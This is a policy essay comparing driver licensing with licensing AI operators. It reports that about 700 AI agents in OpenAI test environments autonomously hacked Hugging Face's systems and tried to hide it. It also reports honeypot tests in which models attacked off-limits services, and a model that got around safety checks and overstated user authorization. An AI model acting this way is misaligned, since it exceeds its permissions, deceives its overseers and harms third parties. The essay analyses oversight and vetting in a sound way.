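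### Whether a person is in control

A driver's license assumes that a person controls the car. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned and executed the attack autonomously, according to Fortune (2026). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that about 700 agents took part, communicating with each other and trying to conceal their actions. OpenAI had given them a task, but no outside user had ordered an attack.

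A license for customers could not have prevented the breach, because no customer was involved. The people most comparable to drivers worked for OpenAI, which does not have to apply for access to its own models. A qualified supervisor would also have struggled to keep up, because one person watching 700 agents during an eight-hour shift could give each about 41 seconds.

The breach doesn't rule out certifying people, as long as the right people need certificates. Someone at OpenAI chose the task, gave the agents their tools and decided how to isolate them. Under the military model, the whole team would have to qualify, and a senior person would have to approve a large test before it began. A law could also make the company liable for what its agents do, just as the model license act of 1926 made car owners liable if they knowingly let minors drive.

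OpenAI itself responded by developing a test of the system, called ExploitGym Honeypot. The test gives a model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with services that are easy to break into but off limits. Riley reported that GPT-6 Cyber attacked those services in 0.07 percent of runs when it had no safety instructions, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI observed no violations when it included the instructions.

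This is a large improvement, but a small failure rate matters more when a company runs many agents. If each run has an independent 0.07 percent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9993^*n*, or 39 percent for 700 runs and 50 percent for 1,000. Agents probably face fewer temptations in ordinary work than in the test, so the real risk per run may be lower. But agents that communicate with each other may turn one violation into hundreds.

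An AI system may go beyond the instructions a person gives it. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses it monitored, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or broken permission controls to try to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This could happen even if a careful, certified user gave a lawful instruction.

### What an examination could measure

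Driving tests predict crashes poorly, but an applicant who can see the road and stop the car is safer than one who can't. With AI, some kinds of skill make a person more dangerous. An expert at breaking into computers would probably do very well on an exam in using GPT-6 Cyber, whether he meant to protect his employer's network or attack someone else's. AI companies therefore have good reason to check identity and purpose first.

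Vetting has limits too. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, and 20 of them intend harm. If the company rejects 90 percent of the malicious applicants and 5 percent of the honest ones, it will turn away 18 malicious people and 499 honest ones. The two malicious applicants who get in may each be able to attack many targets at once, whereas a dangerous driver can hurt only the people he meets on the road.

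After the first check, the company can still watch for suspicious activity and limit each customer to the purpose stated in the application. A malicious applicant would then have to deceive the company more than once.

An examination would be more useful against carelessness. Time gives the example of a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to prepare a legal brief without fully understanding the technology. A practical test for people who direct agents could cover getting permission from a computer's owner, limiting what the agent can access, checking its work and stopping it. These skills would remain useful as the models changed.

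Like the early driving examinations, a test for operators of powerful AI systems might permanently reject few people and still be useful, because applicants would have to study and practice to pass. It could also cover the particular system a person planned to use, much as truck drivers take the road test in a truck.

### Whether anyone knows who the operator is

AI companies can identify their customers more reliably than the states could identify drivers. When a company runs a model on its own computers, every request comes through an account, and the company can check that account's permission each time. A highway patrolman could check a driver's license only after stopping the car. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires by default that requests through its programming interface come from approved networks.

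An account doesn't always correspond to one person, though. Colleagues can share it, a thief can steal it, and a customer can give outsiders access, which OpenAI forbids. The model can't reliably tell who is asking. Anthropic found that one of its models, Mythos 5.1, accepted claims of authorization it could not verify somewhat more readily than another, Claude Opus 5.

The victim of an attack has even less information, since an attack over the internet carries nothing like a license plate to identify its source. The personal number proposed in Time would help if companies attached it to everything a user's agents did and kept the records. The drawback is privacy, because an organization that uses AI to test its own defenses may not want the developer to keep a record of its weak points. Daybreak approval doesn't automatically prevent OpenAI from retaining data.

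### Taking permission away

A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer immediately. This is more effective than revoking a driver's license, because a driver who loses his license may still have a car. But the customer could then apply to a different AI company. To learn that the customer had been cut off, that company would need something like the national register of drivers that Congress created in 1960.

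Operator licensing would be much harder to enforce for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, run them on a private computer and modify them to remove safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies or see who is using them, so revoking a person's license would have no practical effect if they already had a copy.

The Brookings commentary's comparison with pirate radio may even make enforcement look too easy. The Federal Communications Commission can find an illegal station by tracing its signal from a vehicle, but a model running on a private computer doesn't broadcast a signal to trace.

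Restricting the strongest closed models could still give vetted defenders time to find and repair flaws before the same capabilities become available to everyone. This depends on open models continuing to lag behind the leading ones. In 2024 Brookings described open models as smaller and less powerful. A flaw that Mozilla fixes today will be gone from updated copies of Firefox by the time an open model can find it.

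That benefit depends on how long the lag lasts and on whether people install the repairs, which some old equipment never gets. Licensing users can't prevent a dangerous model from spreading, just as licensing drivers can't get a defective car recalled. To prevent the spread entirely, a government would have to regulate the developer and act before the weights were released.

### How much time there is

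The last state to require a driver's examination did so 56 years after the first license laws. Cars improved greatly in that time, but someone who learned to drive one year could still drive the next year's model. AI systems have changed much faster than cars did.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can carry out new kinds of attack on a well-defended corporate network. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model until September 2026, failed all 12 tests. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI released the two Astra models 75 days apart.

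GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the original on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). An examination written in August to cover what these systems could do would have needed rewriting by December.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. A limited set of organizations got the model on September 3, and the company said paying customers would get it within days. By contrast, a new driver in a typical graduated licensing program spends at least six months as a learner. A waiver like the one many states gave existing drivers would make less sense for AI operators, because experience with an old model may not prepare them for what a new one can do.

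AI develops too quickly for a slow licensing system to be practical, but certification can be fast. OpenAI went from simple identity checks in February to a separate approval for its strongest cyber model in November. Anthropic created its three tiers in October, and Google gave vetted defenders early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. A few companies can change their software much faster than 48 legislatures could pass laws and hire examiners.

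A government could build on these programs by requiring every company with a sufficiently dangerous model to vet its users, report revocations and offer appeals. This would take far fewer public employees than examining every user. But companies would be judging customers who pay them, a conflict of interest similar to the one Minnesota created when it paid local officials for each examination. A government would therefore need to audit the companies' decisions.

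The small trials suggested in Time could provide better evidence than the states ever had about driving tests. One group of organizations could require agent operators to pass a practical test while a similar group did not, and researchers could count how often agents in each group exceeded their instructions. Such a trial would have to finish within months to be of much use. The European rule on competent oversight will not apply to high-risk uses until December 2027, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still OpenAI's best model only 15 months before that date.
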